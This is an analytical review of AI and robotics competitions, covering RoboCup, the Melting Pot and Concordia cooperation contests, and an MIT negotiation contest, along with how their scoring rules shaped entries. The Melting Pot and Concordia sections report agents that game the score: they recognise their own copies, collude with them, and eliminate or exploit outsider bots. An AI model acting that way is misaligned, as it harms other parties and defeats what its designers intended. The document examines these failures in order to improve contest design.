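The rules changed more than usual in 2026, when the organisers merged the Humanoid League with the Standard Platform League, where every team had used the same small robot, the NAO. As a result, B-Human, a team from Bremen, switched to a robot twice as tall and more than three times as heavy, and had to prepare for matches with three, five or eleven players a side (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026, *B-Human '26*). *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) reports that B-Human and HTWK Robots of Leipzig played the first eleven-a-side humanoid match.

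The larger teams exposed a weakness in B-Human's code. Each robot regularly works out which teammate should take which position, so that none has too far to walk. The old program checked every possible assignment. There are 720 for six field players but more than 3.6 million for ten, which took about 150 milliseconds to check on a desktop computer. The robots make decisions 60 times a second, which leaves only about 17 milliseconds for each. B-Human adopted a method from the simulation leagues that is roughly 7,000 times as fast. The old method had worked well enough for years, so the team had no reason to replace it until the number of players changed.

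B-Human rewrote the software that detects the ball and controls movement, but kept most of the software that estimates where everything is on the field. The team won all eight of its matches in Incheon, scoring 73 goals and conceding three. Its success after such a drastic rule change suggests that its earlier success did not depend on tricks specific to the old rules.

### Making household tasks harder

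The @Home league, which began in 2006, has used its results more systematically to decide what to change. Its robots perform about ten tests, mostly in a furnished flat that the teams don't see until they arrive. In the "Follow me" test, a robot follows a person. At first each team chose the person, who wore a marker. From 2009 the robot had to follow a stranger, from 2010 it did so in an unfamiliar place, and from 2011 other people walked between the robot and the person. By 2012 the route led through a crowd and into a lift.

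In the first two years, a robot scored only if it completed a whole test, so the organisers could not tell which ability had caused a failure. From 2008 they divided each test into phases and awarded points for each phase a robot completed. Iocchi and colleagues then estimated how much each of nine abilities contributed to each phase. For example, if a phase worth 100 points depended 70% on navigation and 30% on tracking a person, a robot that completed it earned 70 points for navigation and 30 for tracking. They divided a robot's points for each ability by the maximum available to get a percentage. These percentages did not affect the ranking, but they helped the committee decide what to make harder.

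The table shows the best percentage any finalist achieved in each of five abilities, and the average of the best percentages across all abilities measured that year.

| Ability | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 100 | 100 | 21 | 33 | 10 | 26 | 97 |
| Person tracking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 51 | 73 |
| Gesture recognition | 0 | 0 | 62 | 100 | 88 | 44 | 84 |
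| Object manipulation | 3 | 48 | 29 | 49 | 73 | 45 | 93 |
| Cognition | – | – | 17 | 68 | 32 | 36 | 31 |
| Average of all abilities | 49 | 62 | 42 | 63 | 58 | 40 | 75 |

Mapping scores had reached 100% by 2008, so in 2010 the committee moved a mapping test from the competition arena to a real shop. The best score fell to 21%. A real shop is harder to map, but such a large fall also shows that a perfect score in the arena was a poor predictor of how a robot would perform elsewhere. Gesture recognition scores rose from zero in the same year because the committee changed "Follow me" so that people had to command the robot from a distance, where speech works badly. Teams had probably neglected gestures because they could score well without them.

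The average was much higher in 2014 than in 2008, although the committee had made the tests harder. This is good but imprecise evidence of progress. With no objective measure of difficulty, the committee relied on its members' experience to judge it. Iocchi and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates of each ability's contribution are approximate. Robots attempted many tests only once, so a team could lose most of its points through a single accident.

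Scores tended to rise in years when the rules changed little and fall when they changed a lot. In the years with few changes, teams may have been learning general skills or tuning their robots to familiar tests, and it is impossible to tell which from these scores. At IWSLT, a speech-translation contest, organisers also run entries on test sets from earlier years. An @Home team could address the problem in a similar way by repeating one old test alongside the new ones.

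The committee introduced a different safeguard in 2010, the General Purpose Service Robot test. When the test begins, a computer generates a command, such as to fetch a drink or find a person, and the robot has to plan its own response instead of following a fixed routine. Iocchi and colleagues use this test to measure cognition. In 2014, the top score for cognition was lower than the top score for any of the other eight abilities. Fixed routines may have helped teams in the other tests, or planning an unfamiliar task may have been harder for robots at the time.

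### Matching champions from different years

The two-dimensional simulation league offers a more direct test of progress because its old football programs still run. Its organisers left the simulator essentially unchanged from 2003 to 2007 and again from 2010 to 2015. For *Progress in RoboCup Revisited*, Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt took the top four programs from each year of the second period and had every pair play at least 50 matches, more than 17,000 in all. They compared the results with those of an earlier study of the first period.

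The table shows the share of points that each year's top four teams won against the previous year's top four. A win earned three points and a draw earned one. A share of 50% would mean no improvement.

| 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 84% | 73% | 58% | 66% | 56% | 56% | 66% | 50% |

Programs from 2015 took about 80% of the points against those from 2010, but progress was slower than in the first period and had stopped by 2015. Gabel and colleagues suggest that the programs were already so good in 2010 that they had less room to improve.

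They also looked for a kind of overfitting that could develop when the rules stay the same, in which teams design their programs mainly to beat the latest champions. If that were happening, a program should do worse for a year or two and then recover as its rivals forgot how to play against it. Instead, programs kept declining, losing roughly 10–20% of their strength a year. This is good evidence that the teams weren't just learning to beat last year's winners, but it cannot show whether they had overfitted to the simulator, because every match used the same one.

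Teams therefore made real progress over six years without a rule change and showed no sign of overfitting to their opponents, which weakens the case for changing the rules every year. A new rule might still help when progress stalls. Gabel and colleagues favour keeping the simulator fixed for several years, but propose a bold change between these periods, such as letting the ball leave the ground.

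The same few teams dominated throughout. WrightEagle from China and HELIOS from Japan won all six titles between 2010 and 2015, and took the top two places in five of those years. Luck does not explain most of their success, but the weaker team could still win a single final. When Gabel and colleagues replayed the 2010 final 100 times, the champion, HELIOS, won only 19 matches and WrightEagle won 67. They conclude that the stronger team won every later final, but the 2012 replays, which the champion won by 40 to 36, are too close to support that.

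### Playing with strangers

The drop-in player competition is the part of RoboCup most like a cooperation contest. Each team enters a robot that must play alongside robots from other teams. RoboCup introduced these games in three leagues in 2013. The largest version was in the Standard Platform League, where all teams used identical NAO robots, so they competed mainly on their programs. Genter, Laue and Stone, who helped organise the first three years of that version, report on them in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (2016).

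The organisers drew the five-robot sides at random and announced them between half an hour and a few hours before each match. They told teams not to coordinate in advance and had no reason to suspect that anyone did. The robots could message one another in a standard format, giving their position, where they had seen the ball and what they intended to do. Nobody assigned a goalkeeper, so the robots had to divide up the roles themselves.

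Every robot on a side gets the same result, even if one of them did all the work. Having each robot play with many different teammates helps separate their contributions, but it takes a lot of matches. Suppose a good robot improves its side's goal difference by half a goal a match, while everything else makes the result vary with a standard deviation of about two goals. Over six matches, the standard error of the average is 0.8 goals, which is larger than the effect. Reducing it to 0.25 would take about 64 matches. In the 3D simulation league, where matches are easy to run, organisers found that goal differences settled only after they had played about half of all possible pairings of sides. Real robots cannot play that often, so Genter and colleagues added marks from human judges, who watched for good teamwork.

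| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams entered | 6 | 25 | 27 |
| Matches | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Match results counted as | Goal difference | Goal difference | Win, draw or loss |
| Intended weight of judges' marks | Half | Half | Two-thirds |
| Winner | B-Human | B-Human | HTWK |
| Correlation of judges' ranking with match results | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of final ranking with main tournament | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

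The organisers never quite got the balance they wanted between goals and judges' marks. In 2013 the judges' averages ran only from 3.4 to 6.7, while the adjusted goal differences ran from −11 to 10, so goals largely decided the ranking. In 2014 the organisers rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 100, but one robot that hardly ever took the field got such a low mark that nearly all the others ended up close together near the top of the judges' scale. By our calculation, leaving that robot out would have moved rUNSWift, the main tournament's champion, from ninth place to fifth. In 2015 the judges' marks counted for more than intended, and the team with the second-best match results finished sixth.

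The judges' marks were also unreliable. In the two larger competitions the teams supplied the judges, often at short notice, and many were unsure when to award points. In 2014 they could give up to four points for a sensible pass, up to three for receiving one, and up to ten in each half for general participation. Some entrants kept their robots out of goal because they thought goalkeepers had fewer chances to impress the judges. That made the contest slightly mixed-motive, since entrants could improve their own robot's score by avoiding goalkeeping even when their side needed a goalkeeper. More entrants were willing to have their robots keep goal after the organisers changed the marking in 2015.

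### Did the drop-in matches measure something new?

With about twenty teams to compare, the correlations between the drop-in and main tournament rankings in 2014 and 2015 were low enough to be due to chance. Genter and colleagues conclude that strong basic skills and ordinary match software are not enough to succeed with unfamiliar teammates, citing UChile, which came fourth in the main tournament in 2014 but second to last in the drop-in matches. However, UChile's robot failed to play in some of its matches, so its result is weak evidence about teamwork. With only six matches each, the two rankings would also have differed even if they had measured the same skill.

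The drop-in matches probably did measure a lasting strength. Four teams, B-Human, HTWK, Nao Devils and Berlin United, finished in the top five of the drop-in rankings in both 2014 and 2015. For the 20 teams that entered both years, we calculated a rank correlation of 0.47 between the two years' results, somewhat higher than the correlation between drop-in and main tournament results in either year. The strength may partly have been experience with the format, which all four teams had practised at the German Open a few months before each event.

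The successful teams were careful about which teammates their robots relied on, because some robots misjudged their own position and sent false information. B-Human's robot compared each teammate's reports of the ball with its own observations, and relied on a teammate only after several reports had matched. In 2015 the organisers began to check that robots were sending messages, but they could not make robots use the messages they received, and seven teams ignored them all. One of these, NTU RoboPAL, finished fifth with a robot that simply looked for the ball and kicked it. Passes were rare in all three years, so a robot could evidently rank high without much cooperation.

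After the 2014 and 2015 competitions, the five best drop-in robots played as a team against the main tournament's champion. They lost 4–2 in 2014, a respectable result against a team that had scored 42 goals and conceded one in the main tournament. They lost 5–0 in 2015 and played badly together, with several robots going for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that the robots had been programmed to expect unreliable teammates and could not adjust to good ones. Two matches are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible, and organisers of cooperation contests can easily test for the same problem by grouping the highest-ranked agents and checking whether they still cooperate.

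Genter and colleagues recommend using the same three experienced judges for every match, giving more credit for useful positioning away from the ball, and testing scoring formulas on simulated results beforehand. They also asked every team to publish a short description of its strategy, which helped others prepare for the next year. The competition continued in 2016, when B-Human won again, according to Wikipedia's *RoboCup Standard Platform League*. The Humanoid League added drop-in games in 2017. *Advanced Soccer Skills and Team Play of RoboCup 2017 TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018) reports that NimbRo won both the drop-in games and the main tournament in the TeenSize class.

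### Veterans, hardware and shared code

Committees made up of competitors could favour rules that suit their own teams. The drop-in competition had a similar conflict of interest, because Laue belongs to B-Human, which won it twice in the first three years, and Stone's university enters UT Austin Villa. But UT Austin Villa finished 4th, 13th and 15th in those years, so the results don't suggest that the organisers consistently favoured their own teams. To set the difficulty, @Home's committee needs to know which tests are possible but not yet easy, and experienced competitors know this. A contest could use their advice but leave the final decision to people who aren't competing.

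Another concern is that RoboCup rewards years of engineering more than new ideas. B-Human's software has well over 100 components, which a new team cannot quickly match. Ready-made robots reduce some of the work. Liu and Wei (2026), in *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军*, report that 38 teams used robots from one company, Booster Robotics, in 2026, compared with five the year before. Booster told Jiang that this lets teams concentrate on perception, decisions and teamwork, though it has an interest in saying so. Teams with the same company's robots were still unequal. B-Human beat HTWK, which also uses Booster's robots, 8–1 and 6–0 in Incheon. A few established teams also dominated the two-dimensional league, which has no hardware.

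Sharing code helps newcomers more directly, but could make the entries more alike. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) notes that several Standard Platform League teams built on B-Human's published code. Three of the top four drop-in teams in 2014 used B-Human's framework, but so did many teams that finished much lower, so the shared code did not decide the ranking. There is little direct evidence on whether sharing code makes strategies less varied. UT Austin Villa tried to limit any loss of variety when it published the code of its 2015 champion in the 3D simulation league. *UT Austin Villa RoboCup 3D Simulation Base Code Release* (MacAlpine and Stone, 2016) explains that the release left out features such as the high-level strategy, so new teams got a working player but had to decide how it should play. Organisers of a cooperation contest could do the same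 by giving entrants a working agent with no strategy for dealing with partners.

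## What did the Melting Pot contest reward when the other players were hidden?

RoboCup's drop-in matches put one robot from each team among strangers. The Melting Pot contest of 2023 also tested agents among strangers, but in many of its tests one entrant's agents filled several places in the group. An entrant could do well by cooperating with the strangers or by having its own agents cooperate with one another at the strangers' expense, and the ranking did not distinguish between the two.

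The contest drew more than 600 people in over 100 teams. Its organisers, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind, wanted to measure what they called cooperative intelligence. Trivedi and colleagues define this informally as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", with many kinds of partner and in many settings. By social welfare they mean the sum of all players' returns, including the background agents'.

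### The four games

All four substrates are small two-dimensional worlds in which an agent sees only its surroundings. Agapiou and colleagues give the rules.

In Clean Up, seven players earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and players have to leave the orchard to clean it, so each would prefer that someone else do it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, eight players collect green items, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When two players interact, the game applies Axelrod's payoffs to the mix of items each one carries. Each player starts with one item of each colour, so picking up two red items makes a player's mix 75% defection and 25% cooperation.

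In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players share 348 berry plants in three colours. Half the players prefer red and half prefer green. A preferred berry is worth 2 points and any other 1. Berries ripen faster when more plants have the same colour, so an all-red field produces berries three times as fast as an even mix. If everyone eats an equal share, a player who prefers green earns 3 points from an all-red field in the time it takes to earn 1.33 from an even mix. Both groups therefore gain by agreeing on either red or green, but each gains more if they agree on the colour it prefers.

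In Territory, nine players start in separate rooms and earn points for walls painted in their own colour. They can also break through walls and shoot one another. Two hits remove a player for good, and others can then claim its walls.

### Building the strangers

The organisers built the background agents, or bots, in three steps. First, they decided how a bot should behave. For example, it might clean the river only when others were cleaning it. Then they trained a neural network to pursue simple goals on command, and wrote a short script that chose the goal based on what was happening in the game. Finally, they watched each bot play 10 to 30 games with other bots and rejected any that did not behave as intended.

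A scenario combines a substrate with particular bots and a set number of focal agents. In one public resident-mode scenario of Clean Up, four focal agents play with three bots that eat apples but never clean, so the focal agents go hungry unless some of them clean. In another public scenario, this one in visitor mode, three focal agents join four bots that do nearly all the cleaning and hardly eat, so the focal agents waste their time if they clean. The same agents had to play well in both scenarios.

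### Scoring

For each scenario, the organisers averaged the points of the focal agents and ignored those of the bots. AIcrowd (2023), the website that hosted the contest, explains that they then rescaled this average so that the worst of several baseline programs in that scenario scored 0 and the best scored 1. If the baselines ranged from 20 to 120 points, an entry that earned 145 would score 1.25. The organisers averaged these scores within each game and then across the four games.

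An average above 1 was hard to reach because a different baseline could set the standard in each scenario, and the baselines included "exploiters", agents trained directly on the test scenarios.

### The three phases

| | Development | Practice | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 22 public | 12 held-out | All 51 held-out |
| Teams | 73 | 23 | 23 |
| Games played per scenario | 4 | 20 | 80 (20 for eight weaker entries) |
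| Teams that beat the best baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the development phase, teams could study the bots' code and submit two entries a day. The practice phase lasted ten days and used three held-out scenarios from each game. Teams saw their scores on these scenarios but not the bots, and could revise their agents. They then chose up to three of their existing entries for the final, where only the best one counted. AIcrowd stopped showing videos of entries on the leaderboard so that teams would not give away how their agents behaved.

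The number of teams that beat the baseline stayed at eight from one phase to the next, which is fairly weak evidence that success carried over from public to hidden scenarios. They may not have been the same eight teams. The 12 practice scenarios were also among the final 51, so teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test.

### The winning rules

The winning team, Marlshmallows, did not use machine learning. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the separate set of rules that the team wrote for each game:

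- **Clean Up:** The agents line up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest only eat. A cleaner also goes to eat if it sees enough other players in the water.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** The agents collect red items, or green ones if they can't see any red. Once they have two of either colour, they interact with the nearest available player.
- **Allelopathic Harvest:** The agents eat the nearest ripe berry. If there is none, they replant other colours as red. They shoot any green player who comes within range.
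- **Territory:** The agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of paint, and treat any neighbour who doesn't perform it as an outsider. From step 70 they break through walls to take territory from outsiders, whom they also try to shoot.

Agents in Territory used an opening sequence to recognize teammates, as Southampton's programs did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that the Melting Pot contest supplied the teammates.

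The winner of this cooperation contest preferred to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agent does well against strangers who cooperate but badly against copies of itself. With two red items, it earns 3.6 points against a cooperator with two green items, who earns 1.1. When two copies meet with two red items each, they earn about 1.7 points apiece, whereas two agents with two green items each would earn 2.7. This fits the organisers' analysis of eight entries, in which the winner had the lowest estimated ability in this game.

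Other leading teams also tried to distinguish their own agents from outsiders. The team called rookie combined learning with prepared strategies and had its agents identify one another in Territory by the order in which they painted their walls. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with fellow focal agents and defect against everyone else, but its agents couldn't tell the two groups apart, so it trained them simply to cooperate. Tess-v1 trained its Territory agents with a reward of 1 for eliminating a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall.

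### What happened to the outsiders

Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal agents' returns with the bots' returns. When a team's focal agents earned high returns, the bots often earned low ones. In one recorded game of Territory, two focal agents worked together to eliminate the only bot and then divided the territory between themselves.

The four public Territory scenarios may have encouraged this, because their bots either attacked their neighbours or did nothing. Shooting an attacker is self-defence, and an idle bot loses no points when shot, since it never claims a wall. Teams that practised on these scenarios could not train their agents to coexist with active, peaceful bots. Agapiou and colleagues describe eliminating idle bots and claiming the whole map as the rational response in a closely related version of the game. They also note that an agent visiting unconditional cooperators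 in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns the most by always defecting.

Trivedi and colleagues restricted the contest to scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. But an agent could often achieve its goals without promoting social welfare, and it earned no extra points for doing both.

Recognising teammates did not always lead to harm. In one Clean Up scenario, the bots started cleaning if a focal agent did. Some entrants' agents lined up to identify one another, cleaned just long enough to get the bots started, and then left to eat apples. The bots were left with the cleaning, but the river stayed clean and everyone could eat. The organisers did not consider this necessarily antisocial.

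### Did hand-written rules cause the problem?

The organisers' first lesson was that hand-written rules overfitted to the score more than trained agents did. They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and had not accounted for participants programming agents to do so. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) allowed any agent design, so the winner broke no rule.

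Writing rules by hand also let the team watch its agents play, find a weakness and fix it, which was fairly easy because the games were simple. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that trained agents might have done better in games with more complicated rules.

Banning hand-written rules would probably have reduced the problem without removing it. Trivedi and colleagues found that trained agents harmed the bots less, but Tess-v1 rewarded its agents for eliminating players, and rookie added its recognition signals to a trained agent. Hand-written rules can also be cooperative. The agents of monkey_king, another team that used them, tried to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and switched to defection only after others defected repeatedly.

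Entrants had an incentive to build agents that recognised their own copies, because the score counted only the focal agents' returns and all the focal agents in a group belonged to one entrant. If organisers mixed focal agents from several entrants in each group, an agent would gain much less from recognising its own copies, unless the entrants had agreed on a signal beforehand.

### Averaging across games

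The second lesson was that averaging scores across games can reward entrants who do well in only some of them. The top two teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others. This can happen because scores can rise above 1 without limit. An entry that scores 2.9 in one game and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 in the others averages 1.15, which beats an entry that scores 1.1 in all four.

The rescaling can make such extreme scores more likely. If the worst baseline earns 2 points and the best earns 4, an entry that earns 10 scores 4.0, which may reflect the weakness of the baselines more than the quality of the entry. Agapiou and colleagues had already warned that the baselines were poor guides in some scenarios. In the Clean Up scenario with bots that never clean, even an agent trained on that scenario did no better than one that moved at random.

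In hindsight, Trivedi and colleagues would have ranked entrants on each game separately, which they believe would have stopped anyone from winning by doing well in only a few games. Separate rankings would have helped in the example above, where the all-round entry is better in three games out of four. But they would not have shown that an entrant had a general ability to cooperate, because a team could still write four unrelated sets of rules, one for each game, as Marlshmallows did.

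The organisers added that the hidden scenarios might have resembled the public ones more than they had expected. They drew both sets from the same distribution, varying features such as the number of focal agents and the mix of bots, and built the new bots by the same methods as the old. A team that tuned its rules to the 22 public scenarios could therefore expect those rules to work in most of the hidden ones.

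More varied scenarios would have made this kind of tuning less useful, but they would not have corrected the score, because an agent that attacks every outsider can gain from doing so even if it has never met that kind of outsider.

### Counting everyone's returns

The third lesson was that the organisers should have used more than one measure of social welfare. An invented example with two entrants shows how much this can matter. The first entrant's agents raid outsiders, while the second's leave them alone. The group sizes match the public Territory scenarios, with eight focal agents and one bot in resident mode, and one focal agent and eight bots in visitor mode.

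| Points per player | Raider | Peaceful neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Resident mode: each focal agent | 105 | 100 |
| Resident mode: the bot | 0 | 100 |
| Visitor mode: the focal agent | 180 | 120 |
| Visitor mode: each bot | 80 | 100 |
| **Average for focal agents across the two modes** | **142.5** | **110** |
| **Average for all nine players across the two modes** | **92.2** | **101.1** |

The raider wins easily when only the focal agents count, as in the contest, but the peaceful neighbour wins if all nine players count equally. An organiser could also choose a rule between these two by adding a fraction of the bots' average score to the focal agents' average. The bots average 40 points with the raider and 100 with the neighbour, so the neighbour wins once that fraction exceeds about 54%.

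A year before the contest, Agapiou and colleagues had already suggested the bots' average return as a secondary measure, since harm to the bots might indicate how trained agents would affect people. They did not make total return the main measure because the full Melting Pot collection includes zero-sum games, in which the total is always zero. None of the four contest games is zero-sum, so the organisers could have used total return.

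But total return is also flawed, because it rewards agents for letting others exploit them. With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent that cooperates with a constant defector gets 0 and the defector gets 5, for a total of 5. If the agent defects too, each gets 1, for a total of 2. Ranking entrants by the total would favour the agent that never defends itself, but the organisers of this contest wanted agents that antisocial players could not easily exploit.

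It is safer to report the focal agents' returns separately from the bots', and to break down the bots' returns by type, because an agent may be right to lower a defector's return but usually isn't right to lower a reciprocator's.

### A stable ranking of the wrong thing

The ranking was reliable by ordinary statistical standards. Every entry except eight of the weaker ones played each scenario 80 times, and the 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped. To check that a few extreme results had not decided the ranking, the organisers recalculated it without the best and worst quarters of the games. The scores moved closer together, but the order stayed the same.

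These checks show that the same entries would finish in much the same order if they played the same 51 scenarios again. Fawcett and colleagues applied a stricter check to the SAT Competition by redrawing the test problems. Redrawing the Melting Pot scenarios, or leaving out one of the four games, might have changed the order considerably, because the top two teams' results were so uneven.

A ranking that passed those tests could still be a poor measure of cooperation, as the raider's win in the example shows. Checking whether the score measures cooperation requires looking at what the agents did. The organisers discovered the problem by watching videos and examining the bots' returns, neither of which affected the ranking.

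### A later analysis of the entries

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the finalists' results on the 51 scenarios. Several of these researchers had also worked on the contest. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how well each entry performed when a scenario required a given ability and when it did not. They call the second estimate the entry's "base chance".

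The winning entry's estimate was 0.97 out of 1 for coping as a visitor but only 0.42 for reciprocity, among the lowest in the contest. A lower-placed team's entry reached 0.83 for reciprocity. Entries with higher scores, including several trained by machine learning, generally had higher base chances. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

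That conclusion is plausible, but the model alone doesn't establish it. Some of the abilities appeared in only a few scenarios, so an entry with a high overall score was likely to have a high base chance too. The organisers had also assigned some labels, such as "partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism", to exactly the same scenarios, so nobody could separate their effects. Tešić and colleagues used only seven of the sixteen labels. They also did not account for differences between the games, so a low estimate for reciprocity could partly mean that an entry was bad at one particular game. The winner's rules are more direct evidence, because they make its agents collect red items whatever their partners have done.

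Tešić and colleagues estimated abilities but did not re-rank the entries with the bots' returns included. That should be possible for at least the leading entries, because AIcrowd's rules required prizewinners to release their code and the organisers planned to publish all the scenarios. The new ranking would show whether any of the eight teams that beat the baseline also left the other players better off. Many of the organisers had by then moved on to Concordia, where agents could negotiate in words.

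## What have contests between language-model agents shown?

In Concordia, an agent acts by writing sentences, such as an offer to buy apples for two coins each. A second language model, the game master, works out what happens and describes it to the players. Agents can therefore make promises, object to unfair terms or talk others into a strike, which Melting Pot's agents could not do.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 197 people took part in 2024 and made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues published the full analysis in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

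Every team had to use Google's Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). A team's code might store memories, ask the model what other players wanted, or compare the likely results of several actions. The organisers also limited how often an agent could consult the model at each step. Gemma 2 was small even in 2024 and is far behind the models of late 2026. The same is true of the models in the MIT and Prisoner's Dilemma contests described below, so we can learn more from these results about how to design a contest than about what agents can do today.

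### Five settings and a final among the leaders

| Setting | What the players do | Skill tags |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or earn their pay | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State formation | Elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance that their own villagers must support | Negotiation, persuasion |
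| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |

In the final evaluation, each entry first played 14 held-out scenarios with background agents written by the organisers. The leading agents then played one another in cross-play. Smith and colleagues refer to five finalists in some places and six in others, but their results list six agents: the five highest-ranked entries and a simple baseline called the rational agent.

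Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with an agent that looked for common ground among the other players while tracking its own expected profit. His agent had ranked fourth after the held-out scenarios. The agent ranked first at that stage, from the team In2AI, came last of the six in cross-play.

The organisers ranked agents by Elo rating, a number fitted so that rating differences predict who beats whom. After the held-out scenarios, In2AI's agent led Cha's by 24 points, so on the usual Elo scale we would expect it to do better in about 53% of comparisons. In cross-play it finished 128 points behind, which lowers that expected share to about 32%. The later gap is harder to dismiss than the early lead, which was too small to mean much. In2AI's agent chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, and these may have worked better against the organisers'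 agents than against the other finalists.

### What the scores mean

Across all the scenarios, the average agent scored 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Results varied widely, and in one scenario the average came close to 0.9.

The average is hard to interpret because some partners may make the highest theoretical score impossible to reach. Suppose a seller would score 1 by getting the top price, but the buyer's program never pays more than halfway between the lowest and highest prices. A perfect seller would then score only 0.5. Melting Pot's scale had a different problem, because an entry could score far above 1 if the baselines were poor. Organisers could avoid both problems by also reporting the best score they can achieve with each set of partners.

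The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 15 of the 25 entries did better than its best baseline. But Smith and colleagues found that, after allowing for luck, only five were clearly better than the simple rational agent, even though teams had two months to develop their entries.

Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues consider overfitting a likely explanation, since teams could submit an agent every day for two months. The final scenarios may also have been harder, because some included uncooperative partners. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which made earlier scores a poor guide.

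The rational agent could help separate these explanations, because nobody tuned it to the public scenarios. If its score fell from 0.50 on the public scenarios to 0.40 on the hidden ones, while an entry's score fell from 0.65 to 0.43, harder scenarios would account for roughly 0.10 of the entry's 0.22 drop. The other 0.12 would probably be due to overfitting, or to the team choosing a version that had scored well on the public scenarios partly by luck.

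### What the skill tags revealed

The organisers assigned the tags while designing the settings, so they could not fit the tags to the results. Smith and colleagues then estimated how much an average agent's score changed when a scenario had a given tag. Persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that the contest tested cooperation.

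The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because the eight tags were spread across only five settings. Every setting except haggling had the persuasion tag, so it is hard to tell whether agents were bad at persuasion or found haggling easier. The tags for coordination, hidden information and social networks appeared only in the pub setting. The analysis of Melting Pot had the same problem with tags that always appeared together. Organisers could largely solve it by writing two versions of each setting, such as one haggling scenario where an agent must win over a reluctant partner and another where it only has to work out a good price.

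Smith and colleagues used the tags, the setting and the agent's role to predict scores on scenarios left out of the calculation. This worked for many agents, but for some others the predictions were less accurate than guessing the agent's average score. Among the agents whose scores were reasonably predictable, the best differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion.

Some failures had little to do with strategy. Participants often found that an agent's actions did not match its dialogue. An agent that promises to join a strike and then goes to work will do badly however good its plan was. A contest with such a small model therefore partly measures how well each team's code keeps the model's actions consistent with what it says.

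### Which of Melting Pot's faults remained?

Melting Pot's winner could gain by attacking outsiders. Concordia's organisers tried to build settings where an agent does well only if it finds mutual gains. For example, a merchant who refuses every reasonable price sells nothing, and a village that alienates its neighbour faces raiders alone. This was probably the most important improvement, because it changed what an agent had to do to win.

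Ranking agents by comparing them with each other also made it harder to win with one very high score. Cross-play added partners that the organisers had not written. The rules allowed each person to contribute to only one team.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's contest ranked each agent by its own returns and ignored what happened to its partners. Yet the public call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, kept Melting Pot's definition of cooperative intelligence, which includes promoting social welfare. The formal protocol that Smith and colleagues describe would instead score an agent by the share of players who cooperate.

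Suppose an apple is worth 1 coin to the seller and 5 to the buyer. A trade at any price between 1 and 5 creates a total gain of 4 coins, but a seller who gets 4.50 scores higher than one who gets 3. An entrant could therefore move up the ranking by taking a larger share of the gain, as long as its partners still agreed to trade.

The organisers again ran tests in resident mode, with several copies of an agent in one group, and some teams again tried to take advantage of this. One entry was built to detect its own copies and cooperate with them. Another, called Sherlock, looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. They came 20th and 23rd in a list of 26 that included the rational agent. These methods might work better with a more capable model.

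Teams also knew all five settings in advance. The entry that ranked third on the held-out scenarios used a cautious strategy that its team adapted to each scenario, much as Melting Pot's winner had separate rules for each game. Everyone used the same model, but teams had unequal resources for testing. Of the 20 teams that answered a survey, 14 said that limited computing power had held them back.

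Smith and colleagues had results from only one model, Gemma 2. Because they released the entrants' code, researchers could rerun the contest with the 25 entries on a current model. If the order stayed much the same, the original ranking would reflect good ideas about cooperation. If the differences between entries disappeared, much of the code may only have compensated for Gemma 2's weaknesses.

### MIT's negotiation competition

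*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition led by MIT researchers in which 253 participants from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators in plain language instead of code. The instructions were prompts for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each prompted agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

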